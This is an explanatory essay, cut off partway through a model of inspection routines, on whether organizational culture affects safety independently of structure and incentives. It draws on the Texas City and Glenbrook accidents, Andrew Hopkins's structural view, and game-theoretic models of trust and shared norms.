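# Whether organizational culture affects safety independently of incentives and structure

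## What would it mean for culture to be an independent cause?

Organizational culture is the set of beliefs, expectations and habitual practices that members of an organization share and pass on to newcomers. Accident investigators often name it as a cause. The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the Chernobyl disaster and called for such a culture at nuclear plants. Critics argue that culture only reflects how a firm organizes its work and what it rewards, so blaming culture explains little. The two sides disagree about whether two firms with the same reporting lines, budgets and bonuses but different cultures would differ in safety. People ask this about refineries, reactors, airlines and banks, and now about the companies that train the most capable AI systems.

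### Two accounts of one explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the resulting vapor cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, sought to understand BP's "values, beliefs, and underlying assumptions" about process safety. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, as distinct from slips, falls and other personal injuries. The panel concluded that BP had not made process safety a core value across its five US refineries.

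The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top executives first among its organizational findings. BP had set budget-cut targets of 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005. The refinery's bonus plan weighted "cost leadership" at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent, and in 2003–2004 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. BP had also broken up the central safety organization of Amoco, which owned the refinery until the two companies merged in 1999. Amoco's process safety group had reported to a senior vice president.

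The panel and the board also differed over the role of cost-cutting. According to CNN Money's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, while the board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". The panel itself said only that it lacked the information to conclude either way.

Still, the cultural and incentive explanations of the explosion overlap. The board's investigators put the bonus percentages in a chapter titled "BP's Safety Culture", and *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) reports that the board spoke of a "broken safety culture" at the news conference. The forensic engineer Sean Brady explains the explosion without using the word "culture". In his *Texas City refinery explosion*, the problem is that the process safety manager had no direct line to the site leader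 and answered to a manager whose incentive scheme counted only personal safety. All three accounts draw on much the same facts but describe them in different terms, so it takes some care to identify where they disagree about causes.

### What counts as culture

Formal structure means reporting lines, decision rights, ownership, budgets and written procedures. Incentives are the rewards and penalties, from inside or outside the firm, for what people do. Culture is harder to define. NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2025), a paper from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, reports that the agency's 2013 research found no consistent definition of safety culture in the industry.

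The word "culture" has two dominant senses. The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein treated culture as something in people's minds, defining it as "a pattern of shared basic assumptions" that a group learned while solving its problems. The assumptions worked well enough that members teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) adopt this definition in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*.

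The other sense of culture is "the way we do things around here". The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture* (Sorensen, 2002), a survey of the field, traces the phrase through a 1982 management book to Marvin Bower, a managing director of the consultancy McKinsey. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins prefers this sense because managers can see practices and change them, which is much harder with values. *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (Hopkins, 2018) argues that a written rule isn't enough to establish a practice. Signs on Hopkins's university campus tell cyclists to dismount, but nobody does and nothing happens to them, so dismounting is not part of the culture there. Where holding the handrail on the stairs is the practice, a colleague will show at least mild disapproval of anyone who doesn't.

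The choice between these senses can settle the dispute before anyone looks at evidence. Measuring injuries and paying bonuses for low costs are also things "we do around here". If they count as culture, the Texas City bonus plan is both an incentive and part of the culture, and nobody can ask what culture does while incentives stay fixed. Hopkins comes close to this view in a talk, *The use and abuse of culture* (2018): "The organisational practices are the culture." The nuclear advisory group's definition has the same problem, since its drafters called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural". Evidence that this kind of safety culture prevents accidents would not show whether attitudes in particular have any effect. Some definitions go further and include the result. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a positive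 safety culture as shared values, actions and behaviors that demonstrate a commitment to safety, so culture in this sense can hardly explain why people act safely.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) separates shared values and beliefs from an organization's structures and control systems, and describes behavioral norms as the product of their interaction. Asking whether culture has its own effect on safety requires some separation of this kind. The habit of reporting a near miss belongs to culture, while the written rule that requires the report and the bonus someone loses by filing it belong to structure and incentives. A colleague's disapproving look is harder to classify because it is a penalty, but it fits better with culture because it comes from a shared expectation rather than the pay plan.

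Safety culture is the part of an organization's culture that governs how people notice danger, discuss it and weigh it against other goals. By this definition, every organization has a safety culture, good or bad. Safety climate is narrower. It consists of employees' shared perceptions of how much safety counts in their workplace, which a questionnaire can measure. Researchers often write "safety culture" when they have measured climate.

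### Four causal claims

Culture has an independent effect if changing it would change outcomes while structure and incentives stayed fixed. People who say "culture matters" may mean this or several other things, which one example from Texas City can illustrate. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, managers there did not encourage staff to report safety problems, and some workers feared retaliation if they did.

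The silence may have been only a symptom. In that case, budget cuts wore out the equipment and also led people to believe that complaining was pointless, but the equipment would have failed whether or not anyone spoke up. Alternatively, the cuts may have done their damage through the silence. Three BP engineers gave this kind of explanation after accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. They said that cost pressure discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and "eventually staff stopped asking".

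Another possibility is that, under the same budget and bonus plan, operators could either have spoken up because each expected the others to back them, or kept quiet because everyone else did. Culture would then determine which pattern the refinery got. Finally, culture may have come before the structure, since executives who assume that accidents happen to careless individuals will tend to write a bonus plan that counts individual injuries.

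| Claim | Chain | If culture changes while structure and incentives stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture reflects structure | structure → culture; structure → outcome | The outcome stays the same |
| Culture carries structure's effect | structure → culture → outcome | The outcome changes, until structure pulls the culture back |
| Culture selects among outcomes | structure + culture → outcome | The outcome changes and can stay changed |
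| Culture shapes structure | culture → structure → outcome | The outcome stays the same, because the structure has not moved |

In the bottom row, culture affects safety by shaping structure, so its independent effect is zero by definition, even though it is the first cause in the chain. A careful comparison of firms with identical structures would miss culture's influence. The claims can also all be true of one firm, for different habits or at different times.

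Showing that structure and incentives produce culture does not establish the structural view's further claim that culture therefore has little or no force of its own. Suppose a warehouse owner installs sprinklers to get an insurance discount. The discount fully explains why the sprinklers are there, but the sprinklers still put out the fire. If someone shut off the water, they would not put it out, even with the discount still in place. To show that culture has no force, a critic has to show that structure affects the outcome by some other route.

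If structure fixes culture completely, then structure is the better thing to change, and someone who knew the structure in full could predict the culture. Hopkins means something close to this in *Organising for Safety* when calling structure the real source of culture. The same idea lies behind Hopkins's complaint about the phrase "a culture of casual compliance", which people applied to Texas City. As a description, the phrase leads people to ask why the rules were ignored, but treating it as a root cause stops the inquiry and shifts blame onto the workforce. This is good advice about where to look next, but it doesn't show that casual compliance was harmless. Hopkins's own talk includes an example of culture affecting safety, in which a new worker puts on a safety harness, the others scoff, and the worker takes it off.

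### Four tests and what can spoil them

Four kinds of evidence could help distinguish between these claims. Each has a typical confounder, a third factor that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome and so can make a comparison misleading.

One test is to compare safety across organizations with similar structures. If structure determines culture, these organizations should have similar cultures and similar safety records. James Reason pointed to airlines, which fly much the same aircraft with crews trained and licensed to similar standards. Yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. Reason thought safety culture accounted for "the lion's share" of the gap, though he granted that national and company resources also played a part. No measurement of culture supports that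 estimate. Airlines with the same aircraft can still differ in maintenance budgets and in how strictly their governments inspect them. Unmeasured differences like these are the main threat to such comparisons, so comparing firms under one owner or one regulator gives better evidence.

A second kind of evidence is the persistence of old habits under a new structure. Reason's ideal safety culture would persist in this way, since it keeps pushing toward safety "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns", though Reason admitted that real organizations rarely manage this. Texas City offers a small example. After BP dismantled Amoco's central safety office, nobody updated Amoco's engineering specifications, yet the former Amoco refineries kept using them. But a specification is a written procedure, so apparent cultural persistence may be leftover structure, such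 as old manuals and equipment that reorganizations have not changed.

Researchers also have not agreed on how long a habit must persist after incentives change before it counts as evidence that culture is an independent cause. Bisbey et al. (2019), in *Safety culture*, describe safety culture as relatively stable and gradually shaped, whereas Hopkins holds that cultures begin to change as soon as managers face real consequences. A two-year lag before habits began to change would therefore be an anomaly on Hopkins's view but not on Bisbey et al.'s.

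The most direct test would change culture and nothing else. BP came close to doing this at Texas City. Hopkins recounts that a few months before the explosion, the company held workshops to teach staff there to spot weak signals of danger. Staff became good at it and began to send in reports, but BP had set aside no extra resources to respond. No action followed, and people soon became disillusioned. This suggests that training people to notice danger is not enough by itself, although it is a single case with no comparison site.

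Most culture programs are weak evidence that culture has an independent effect, because leaders who want a new culture usually change the rewards too. When Shell ordered vessels from a Korean shipyard with a high death rate, it insisted that the yard dismiss managers when workers died, and safety improved dramatically. This is at least as much an example of changed incentives as of an organization overriding a national culture, which is how Hopkins presents it.

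The remaining test is to follow people who change employers. If they keep their old habits under the new firm's rules and pay, something other than the new firm's structure is influencing them. Selection can confound this test because people choose where to work and firms choose whom to hire. An engineer who stays careful after a move may simply be a careful person. In Hopkins's view, culture belongs to groups, and the same worker may be cautious at the factory and reckless at the hang-gliding club. Evidence from people who change employers is therefore strongest when several arrive together, or when one person's habits spread to colleagues whose pay and duties have not changed.

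### Hindsight and rare disasters

Much of the material in this debate comes from accident reports, which are weak evidence for any of the four claims. Investigators are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an event was once we know it happened. An investigator who knows that the tower overflowed will read every earlier memo with that outcome in mind.

Sampling is also a problem. Reiman and Rollenhagen's *Safety Culture* lists disasters behind which people have found weak safety culture: Texas City, Fukushima, Piper Alpha, Deepwater Horizon and the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. A list of disasters doesn't show how often the same investigators would find the same weakness at sites where nothing went wrong. The Baker Panel examined all five of BP's US refineries, only one of which had suffered the 2005 explosion, and found tolerance of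 serious deviations from safe practice, and apparent complacency, at every one. Perhaps the other four were lucky, or perhaps these faults are common and do little to predict an explosion. The panel wasn't trying to find out which, and its charter told it to leave the causes of the accident to others. It also assessed the refineries in 2006, after the explosion, and wrote mainly about deficiencies.

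Documents written before an accident are better evidence than later accounts because hindsight cannot have influenced them. Before the 2005 Texas City accident, managers warned in a 2001 presentation that a worker would die within three to four years without significant improvement, and a March 2004 audit found that a fifth of the open process safety action items were overdue. But documents are more likely to record incentives and structure than culture. Companies write down bonus formulas, for example, but a habit of keeping quiet usually leaves no record, so investigators have to reconstruct it from interviews with people who already know about the accident.

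The alternative is to measure culture at many sites in advance and wait to see which ones have disasters. Disasters are too rare for that to work, so researchers count lesser events as proxies. Morrow and colleagues used measures including unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspection findings and safety complaints to the regulator, and found that survey scores at US nuclear plants correlated with several of them. A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the risk it stands for. At Texas City the personal injury rate was very low, and BP executives took its improvement as a sign that safety was headed in the right direction while process safety got worse. Three workers died at the site in 2004, but BP's injury rate counted each death the same as any other recordable injury.

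## What is the argument that culture only follows structure?

The structural view is that structure and incentives produce culture, so culture has little or no effect of its own. Andrew Hopkins, one of the main advocates of this view in industrial safety, wants to drop the term "safety culture". Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, calls this the most radical of the critical positions on safety culture. Hopkins keeps the idea of culture, though, and says only that structure determines an organization's culture "to a large extent". SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* quotes this claim from the first page of his 2019 book *Organising for Safety*.

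### From outside pressure to habit

Hopkins starts from the premise that culture belongs to groups rather than individuals. One company promoted safe behavior at home as well as at work because it wanted safety to become a "core personal value" for its workers. Hopkins thinks this amounted to trying to change the culture of groups outside the workplace, and was most unlikely to succeed.

The next premise is that culture is best seen as collective practice, and practices are easier for managers to change than values. Hopkins adds that values tend to follow practices, because people are uncomfortable when they act against what they believe.

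Hopkins also treats a phrase like "a culture of casual compliance" as a description that needs explaining. Hopkins's explanations for why people follow rules only when it suits them include poor supervision, incentives to take shortcuts, and procedures that are hard to follow, all of which managers can change.

Such arrangements reflect what leaders care about. Edgar Schein argued that leaders create culture through what they systematically pay attention to, including what they measure, control and reward. Hopkins has at different times named structure and leadership as the source of culture, and now combines the two by arguing that leaders who want a certain result build the structure that produces it. Leaders' priorities may depend in turn on regulators, markets, public opinion and the threat of prosecution. The full argument is that outside pressure shapes leaders' priorities, leaders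 build structures, structures produce practices, and practices shape values.

BP's reorganization after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout illustrates the middle of this chain. BP put a safety and operational risk manager on the management committee of each business unit. These managers reported to more senior safety managers, in a line that ran up to the chief executive, so they could oppose the head of their unit without risking their careers. The process safety manager at Texas City had no such protection in 2005. One of the new managers told Hopkins that "structure builds culture". But this is one manager's opinion, and Hopkins gives no measure of safety before and after the change.

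### A railway that ran on time

Hopkins's most detailed example is a crash at Glenbrook, west of Sydney, on December 2, 1999. *Special Commission of Inquiry Into the Glenbrook Rail Accident Interim Report* (McInerney, 2000) describes how a fault turned two successive signals red. A signaller allowed a long-distance train, the Indian Pacific, to pass the first signal, and it stopped at the second. The signaller then let a commuter train through, and both the signaller and the driver believed the track ahead was clear. The commuter train hit the back of the Indian Pacific, killing seven passengers.

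Hopkins traces the crash partly to a "culture of on time running" and describes the organizational arrangements behind it. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, after each peak period. Many employees' only job was to keep trains on time. A driver who arrived late faced intimidating questions from a supervisor ("You lost time, son? Where?") and, in extreme cases, a fine or a day's suspension. Management also faced political and public pressure to run trains on time.

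The inquiry heard evidence that fits this account. *Special Commission of Inquiry Into the Glenbrook Rail Accident Final Report* (McInerney, 2001) found that supervisors visited signal boxes only in peak periods and supervised only punctuality. With one possible exception, they didn't know how to operate the boxes. A driver testified that the railway charged another driver with making a mischievous report after an electrician found no fault in a signal that the other driver had reported as defective.

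But in Hopkins's account of the crash, the driver was speeding to make up time. McInerney's final report instead attributes the concern for punctuality to the signaller and the train controller, who failed to appreciate the danger of sending trains through a section with a failed signal. The fines and suspensions that Hopkins lists fell on drivers, so they can't directly explain what the signaller and controller did, though the supervisors in the signal boxes might. McInerney also thought that public criticism had filtered down through the railway until employees in every job felt the importance of punctuality, which sounds more like a shared belief.

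McInerney concluded that the railway needed both a safety management system and a safety culture, because staff attitudes can keep a good system from working well. McInerney thought a more risk-aware signaller would have wondered whether the first train had cleared the section and would have tried to reach its driver by radio. This is plausible, but McInerney made that judgment after the crash. Railway Gazette reported that the inquiry identified 23 contributing factors, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them mattered.

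The same railway offers a possible but weak counterexample. McInerney thought that breaking up the old rail authority had destroyed an earlier safety culture, which supports Hopkins. Yet during the 2000 Olympics, before Parliament had acted on the inquiry's proposals for reorganization, the staff kept the network running with minimal disruption. McInerney credited their cohesion and called it a "temporary culture shift". But McInerney attributed the shift to staff knowing that the world was watching, which is an outside incentive, and the Games may also have brought extra money and planning.

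### Seat belts and a shipyard

Hopkins uses seat belts to argue that beliefs follow behavior. Few people wore belts when carmakers introduced them. Governments then made belts compulsory and fined people who didn't wear them, so buckling up became a habit, and people came to believe it was a good idea. Behavior can change quickly after such a law. According to Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection*, about 75 percent of drivers whose cars had belts wore them in the first year of the law in the Australian state of Victoria.

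Beliefs can also change behavior without a new penalty. Fhaner and Hane (1973), in *SEAT BELTS*, gave information about belts to employees of a large steel company who had not worn one during four weeks of observation. These employees came to hold more favorable beliefs than a control group, and more of them began to wear belts. In the group with the strongest effect, almost 45 percent wore a belt at least once in the next fourteen weeks. That is a lenient measure, and the effect on use faded, although the change in beliefs was still present three months later. Still, if beliefs only followed behavior, the information should have had no effect on use, though an advocate of the structural view could fairly say that the law did more.

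In the 2018 talk, Hopkins said that the first time a worker died at the Korean shipyard, the yard dismissed the senior manager of that area, as Shell's contract required, and safety behavior changed "just like that". Hopkins doubts that national culture ever caused the high death rate in Korean shipyards and points instead to the country's level of economic development, since British employers tolerated similar dangers in the 19th century.

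Hopkins doesn't name the yard or give dates or death counts. In the written version, Shell also supervised the contract closely, so the threat of dismissal may not have been the deciding factor. The story still reasonably illustrates how quickly behavior can respond to incentives, but it provides little evidence about whether the workers' beliefs changed or whether safe habits lasted after Shell's vessels left.

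### Hospitals and chief executives

Ted Baker, who chairs England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), applies the argument to hospitals in *Culture follows structure* (2026). Baker notes that major inquiries into patient safety have called for cultural change for thirty years, yet the same failures recur. Baker argues that this happens because culture emerges from the conditions in which people work, and reverts if those conditions stay the same. In this view, staff who keep quiet about danger are making a "rational adaptation" to a system that doesn't act on what they say.

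Baker therefore wants the law to require safety management systems in health care, as it does in aviation. Health care organizations would have to name board members accountable for safety, look for hazards before they cause harm, check that controls work, and promote honest reporting. Baker credits this approach with large reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail, but doesn't separate its effect from that of better technology or training.

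Baker also counts some things as structure that look more like culture. In the hospitals with the strongest safety cultures, accountability was clear, leaders "asked hard questions", and staff believed that raising a concern would make a difference. Clear accountability is part of formal structure, but the staff's belief is not. That belief could come from a good reporting system or from years of working with colleagues who listened.

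Hopkins and Baker would also use penalties differently. Hopkins admires a contract under which a manager lost their job after a death. Baker warns that organizations tend to manage the data instead of learning from it when poor results may bring sanctions, and so wants early warnings to be exempt from sanctions, which would be kept for more serious signals. Near misses are much easier to hide than deaths. Both positions rely on structure, but they differ on which structure produces honesty.

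Jay Lorsch and Emily McTague made a similar argument about business in "Culture Is Not the Culprit", a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article. They interviewed current or former chief executives of Ecolab, Delta, Ford and Novartis. According to Smith's *Focus on Business Problems to Fix Culture*, they concluded that culture "isn't something you 'fix'" and that it changes after leaders put new processes or structures in place to solve business problems. Their evidence is four executives' accounts of their own companies, and the article is more about business performance than safety. Denison Consulting's *Fixing the Culture and the Business at the Same Time* uses the same four cases to argue that culture change was critical to success. Denison sells culture consulting, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but interviews with four executives can't rule it out.

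The evidence better supports the narrower claim that telling people to change rarely works. *Culture Change that Starts with Systems* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) describes an 18-month study of 164 senior leaders. Many of their organizations had launched formal culture initiatives such as posters and training, and 72 percent of those organizations saw no real improvement in trust. In a chapter of *Safety Cultures, Safety Models*, edited by Gilbert, Journé and colleagues, the safety consultant Dominic Cooper reports that the link between attitudes and actual safety performance is weak or non-existent. These findings are evidence against posters and attitude campaigns, but a group's habits and expectations may still affect safety, since a poster may fail to change them.

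### Objections and replies

Hopkins grants that group norms can explain what an individual does, as when a new worker stops wearing a safety harness because the others scoff. In the written version, Hopkins concedes more, saying that if workers wear hard hats but not harnesses, although the rules require both, we can be fairly sure that management created the practice of wearing hard hats and that the practice of not wearing harnesses emerged from within the group.

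The structural reply is that a written rule is only a small part of structure. Perhaps supervisors check for hats and ignore harnesses, or harnesses slow the work down and the bonus depends on speed. If so, better enforcement would get the harnesses worn. That may well be right, but it suggests that group norms matter most where enforcement is weak. In dangerous work, a lot depends on behavior that supervisors can't easily see. They can spot a missing hard hat from across the yard, but may not notice that a signaller had a doubt and didn't mention it.

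A more basic problem is that leaders choose structures based on their own beliefs, so culture may come first. Hopkins's shipyard story starts with Shell's culture, which was formed in Europe and would not have accepted the Korean death rate. Hopkins also told Safety Solutions that without support at the top, people trying to improve safety "may as well quit and move on". In *Structure Does NOT Create Culture*, Long goes further and calls structure a subset of culture, but this makes it impossible to ask what effect either has while the other stays fixed.

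Hopkins answers by pointing to pressures outside the firm. Many chief executives today are passionate about safety, whereas their counterparts two generations ago apparently were not. Hopkins doubts that executives have become morally better and finds it more plausible that people have become less forgiving of workplace deaths. This explains the trend well, but it doesn't explain why two executives who face the same laws and public at the same time build different structures. Public opinion is also a set of shared beliefs, although it isn't the firm's culture.

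The objection has limits too. One executive's conviction becomes organizational culture only if others share it and pass it on, for instance by promoting people who hold it. And if leaders' beliefs affect safety only through the structures they build, culture still has no independent effect.

Hopkins's examples also can't show that culture has no other source. In the seat-belt and shipyard cases, behavior changed after someone changed the penalties, which shows that penalties can work but doesn't test whether culture can. Hopkins could point to BP's failed training program before the Texas City explosion, but one failure doesn't show that all such programs must fail. Hopkins also cites a study by Mearns and Yule, who found that workers' perceptions of management's commitment to safety mattered more than national values. But those perceptions are part of what researchers call safety climate.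 The finding suggests that the organization matters more than the nation, but it doesn't show that structure matters more than culture.

### What would refute the structural view

A lasting difference in safety between groups with the same rules, resources, rewards and outside pressures would count against the view, if researchers had measured a difference in the groups' norms beforehand. So would a program that changed only a group's norms and improved safety for years. A small effect in either case would refute the claim that culture has no effect of its own, but not Hopkins's claim that structure determines culture "to a large extent".

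Such a test is fair only if advocates say in advance what counts as structure. Schein's account of what leaders pay attention to includes what they merely "notice and comment on". If every remark by a manager counts as structure, an advocate can always find some structural difference between two groups, and no comparison could refute the view.

The speed of change is another test of the argument. Hopkins expects change to start quickly and dismisses the idea that changing a large organization's culture takes five to seven years. McInerney expected attitudes on the Sydney railway to take at least three to five years to change. In January 2003, less than two years after McInerney's final report, another State Rail Authority train crashed at Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing seven people. McInerney led that inquiry too and again found failures of safety management, according to Rail Express'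 *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* (2004). These failures fit McInerney's slower timetable, but they also fit Hopkins's view if managers at the authority had never faced real consequences.

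## How can the same incentives support different cultures?

Economists usually explain behavior by incentives, but several economic models of culture suggest that two firms with the same structure and incentives could still have different cultures. A person's best choice often depends on what they expect others to do. The same incentives can therefore support more than one stable pattern of behavior, a situation economists call multiple equilibria.

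### A game of trust

The simplest example is a game that the economist David Kreps (1990) used in *Corporate culture and economic theory*. In the version in *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012), player 1 first decides whether to trust player 2. If player 1 doesn't, both get P (punishment). If player 1 does, player 2 can either honor the trust, which gives both players C (cooperation), or betray it, which gives player 2 D (defection) and player 1 S (the sucker's payoff). The payoffs are ranked D > C > P > S.

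Suppose C is 4, D is 10, P is 1 and S is −10. If the two play only once, player 2 will betray, because 10 is more than 4. Player 1 expects this and refuses to trust, so both get 1 when they could have had 4.

Now suppose they play again every period, with no fixed end, and player 1 trusts until the first betrayal and never again after it. Player 2 has to choose between C in every period and D once followed by P forever. The choice depends on the discount rate r, which measures how much less a payoff is worth when it comes one period later. At a rate of 0.1, for instance, 1.10 next period is worth 1 now. A payoff of 1 in every future period is worth 1/r now, so player 2 does at least as well by honoring trust if

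C + C/r ≥ D + P/r, or r ≤ (C − P)/(D − C).

With these numbers the threshold is 3/6, or 0.5. If player 2 discounts the future by less than that, trust can last.

But mutual distrust is also stable, at any discount rate. Suppose player 1 never trusts and player 2 would betray any trust. If player 1 trusts anyway, player 1 gets −10 instead of 1. Player 2 can't do better alone either, since honoring trust once would lower player 2's payoff by 6 and wouldn't lead player 1 to trust again.

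If D rises to 16, the threshold falls to 3/12, or 0.25. The table shows how this affects a player 2 whose discount rate is 0.3.

| Payoff from one betrayal (D) | Highest r at which trust can last | Value of honoring trust at r = 0.3 | Value of betraying it at r = 0.3 | Stable patterns at r = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.3 | Trust or distrust |
| 16 | 0.25 | 17.3 | 19.3 | Distrust only |

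At this discount rate, trust can last as long as D is no higher than 14. If D is between 4 and 14, incentives don't settle the outcome, which depends on what the players expect of each other. Above 14, incentives destroy trust even if both players start out believing in it.

Trust may not return when the temptation goes away. If D rises to 16 and then drops back to 10, distrust is still stable, so a firm that scraps a bad bonus plan may keep the habits the plan produced. But a penalty that pushed D below 4 would leave player 2 with nothing to gain by betrayal. This is roughly what happened in Andrew Hopkins's shipyard story, where managers lost their jobs when workers died.

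### Reporting a fault

Suppose player 1 is an engineer who finds a possible fault, and player 2 is a manager with a bonus for staying on schedule. The engineer trusts the manager by reporting the fault. The manager can honor the report by stopping work to fix the problem, or use the warning to hide the fault until the bonus is paid and then blame the engineer for it. If engineers report nothing, faults turn up late and everyone does poorly. A bigger schedule bonus raises D.

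Two plants could have the same bonus plan and organization chart, yet engineers might report faults at one and keep quiet at the other. A newcomer at either plant would do best to follow the local habit. Ted Baker's point that silence can be rational holds here, but speaking up is just as rational where managers act on reports, even though the payoffs are identical.

Gibbons and Henderson describe a real practice of this kind at Toyota. Every worker on the production line can pull the andon cord, a rope that alerts a supervisor to a problem. If the supervisor can't solve it fairly quickly, the whole line may stop, which is enormously expensive. No formal contract can specify when a worker ought to pull the cord. Workers have to use their judgment and believe that no one will punish them for it, and supervisors have to believe that workers won't pull it just to get a rest. Gibbons and Henderson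 call such an understanding a relational contract, meaning that the parties keep to it because they value their continuing relationship, since a court could not enforce it. They infer the contract from how the cord works and don't test for it.

The discount rate per period depends partly on how often the parties deal with each other. Someone who discounts the future by 10 percent a year discounts it by less than 1 percent a month. If faults come up monthly, the rate is well below the threshold of 0.5. If the manager's good faith is tested only once in five years, the rate per period is 61 percent, and with the same payoffs trust fails. Honest reporting of everyday faults could therefore coexist with silence about rare, serious ones, unless a betrayal over a serious fault would also end the everyday reporting.

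### Colleagues and bonuses

Culture also affects what colleagues expect of each other. Kets (2021), in *Organizational Design*, considers a team whose members get a bonus if their project succeeds. Working takes effort, and nobody can observe who worked. In one of Kets's illustrations, each person who shirks multiplies the chance of success by 0.4, so a team of two has a 100 percent chance if both work, 40 percent if one does and 16 percent if neither does.

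Suppose the cost of working is 1. If your colleague works, your effort adds 60 percentage points to the chance of success, so working is worthwhile if the bonus for success is above about 1.67. If your colleague shirks, your effort adds only 24 points, and the bonus must exceed about 4.17. Below 1.67, no culture can make it worthwhile for both of you to work. Above 4.17, you both work whatever you expect of each other. Between those values, each of you works if you expect the other to work, and shirks otherwise.

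Kets then adds culture to the model as a source of first impulses. People notice their own impulse to work or to shirk, infer that others probably feel the same, and choose their best response. Two organizations with the same payoffs but different cultures can therefore behave differently. The more reliably a culture prompts people to work, the smaller the bonus the organization needs, so culture can partly replace incentives. But a shared impulse helps only if it is an impulse to work. Where most people are inclined to shirk, the organization is better off if they are unsure what their colleagues will do.

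The result depends on effort being worth more when others make an effort too. That seems right for reporting faults, since a report is of little use if nobody follows it up, but it may be wrong for double-checking. If two inspectors look for the same crack, each has more reason to skip the inspection when the other is careful, so a shared expectation of care could make people less careful.

### Principles for unforeseen events

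In a real plant, nobody can list in advance every fault that might occur or the right response to each. Kreps saw culture as a way to deal with this problem. As Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective*, the employer usually decides how to respond to an unforeseen event, and employees then have to judge whether the employer acted fairly. They can judge this only if they and the employer have a similar idea of what fairness requires.

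A principle can provide that idea if it is a focal point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock, though many other places would do as well. For Kreps, corporate culture is partly the principle and partly how an organization communicates it. People learn from it "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done".

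Suppose the principle at a refinery is "when in doubt, shut down". An operator who sees a strange pressure reading has no rule for it, but can predict that the manager will back a shutdown. The manager then has a reason to back it even if the reading turns out to be harmless, because a reprimand would make the staff wonder whether the principle was really "shut down only if you are sure".

In Kreps's theory, the reputation for fair dealing belongs to the firm, so it can survive a manager's departure. Each manager protects it because each has a stake in the firm's name, but this incentive is weaker if managers expect a promotion elsewhere before anyone discovers the problems they ignored.

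The trust game explains why several patterns can be stable, but not why one principle becomes focal rather than another, a large gap that Kreps acknowledged. Kreps wrote that economists still lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen. According to Itoh, Kreps later built a formal model of unforeseen events, but it was static, so it couldn't describe how a principle develops over time.

### Shared knowledge and shared beliefs

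Other economists have tried to fill parts of this gap. Jacques Crémer (1993), in *Corporate Culture*, treats culture as knowledge that employees share but people outside the firm mostly lack, including a common vocabulary, facts about the firm and rules of behavior. On this account, cultures can differ even where nobody has any reason to cheat. For example, an operator who writes "level high" in a shift log may alarm one crew but not another, depending on what the phrase has meant in the past.

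Eric Van den Steen studies beliefs about the right way to do things. In his 2010 model, people prefer to work with others who agree with them, because they expect such colleagues to make good decisions. Managers therefore hire people who think as they do, and the staff come to agree even more as they learn from the same experiences. Two firms that start with slightly different beliefs can end up with very different ones, and both can be wrong. For example, if a crew takes the same shortcut for ten years without an accident, its members come to share the belief that it is safe.

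*Birds of a Feather* (Van den Steen and Li, 2020) models how shared beliefs and preferences give rise to norms, which people may then enforce even when the norms go against their own beliefs. So some of the workers who scoffed at a new colleague's safety harness may have privately thought it sensible.

*Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* (Gorton and Zentefis, 2021) goes further and uses culture to explain why firms exist. A manager who needs a part can buy it under a detailed contract, but contracts always have gaps. The manager can instead make the part in-house, pay workers a fixed wage and rely on shared norms to fill the gaps. The manager picks whichever method gives the better result, so the firm's boundary is where contracts begin to work better than culture.

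Employees decide for themselves what a manager's instructions mean. Gorton and Zentefis quote an email about a company party from Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of Uber: "We do not have a budget to bail anyone out of jail." They suggest that an employee could take it to mean that any behavior short of getting arrested is acceptable. Employees compare their interpretations with those of their colleagues, and the resulting culture may not be the one the chief executive wanted.

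Two firms with identical technology can therefore have different cultures and make different decisions about what to produce in-house. Unlike the trust game, this model starts with people who already differ in their personal values and in how they interpret a message. It shows how a culture can turn small differences into large ones, but not that identical people under identical incentives would diverge. Culture also shapes structure in this model, because what a firm makes in-house is part of its structure.

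### Different routines by chance

Sylvain Chassang's *Building Routines* (2008) shows how identical pairs can diverge. In the model, someone pays for work without knowing which kinds are useful. Gibbons and Henderson describe a simple version that fits a plant manager and an inspector quite well.

Each month the manager decides whether to fund inspections. The inspector knows which checks are useful, but the manager doesn't. A useful check takes effort and sometimes finds nothing, while a useless one takes no effort and never finds anything. When an unfamiliar check finds nothing, the manager can't tell whether the inspector was unlucky or idle. To discourage idleness, the manager threatens to withdraw funding for several months after such a result, and will sometimes have to withdraw it from an inspector who did a useful check.

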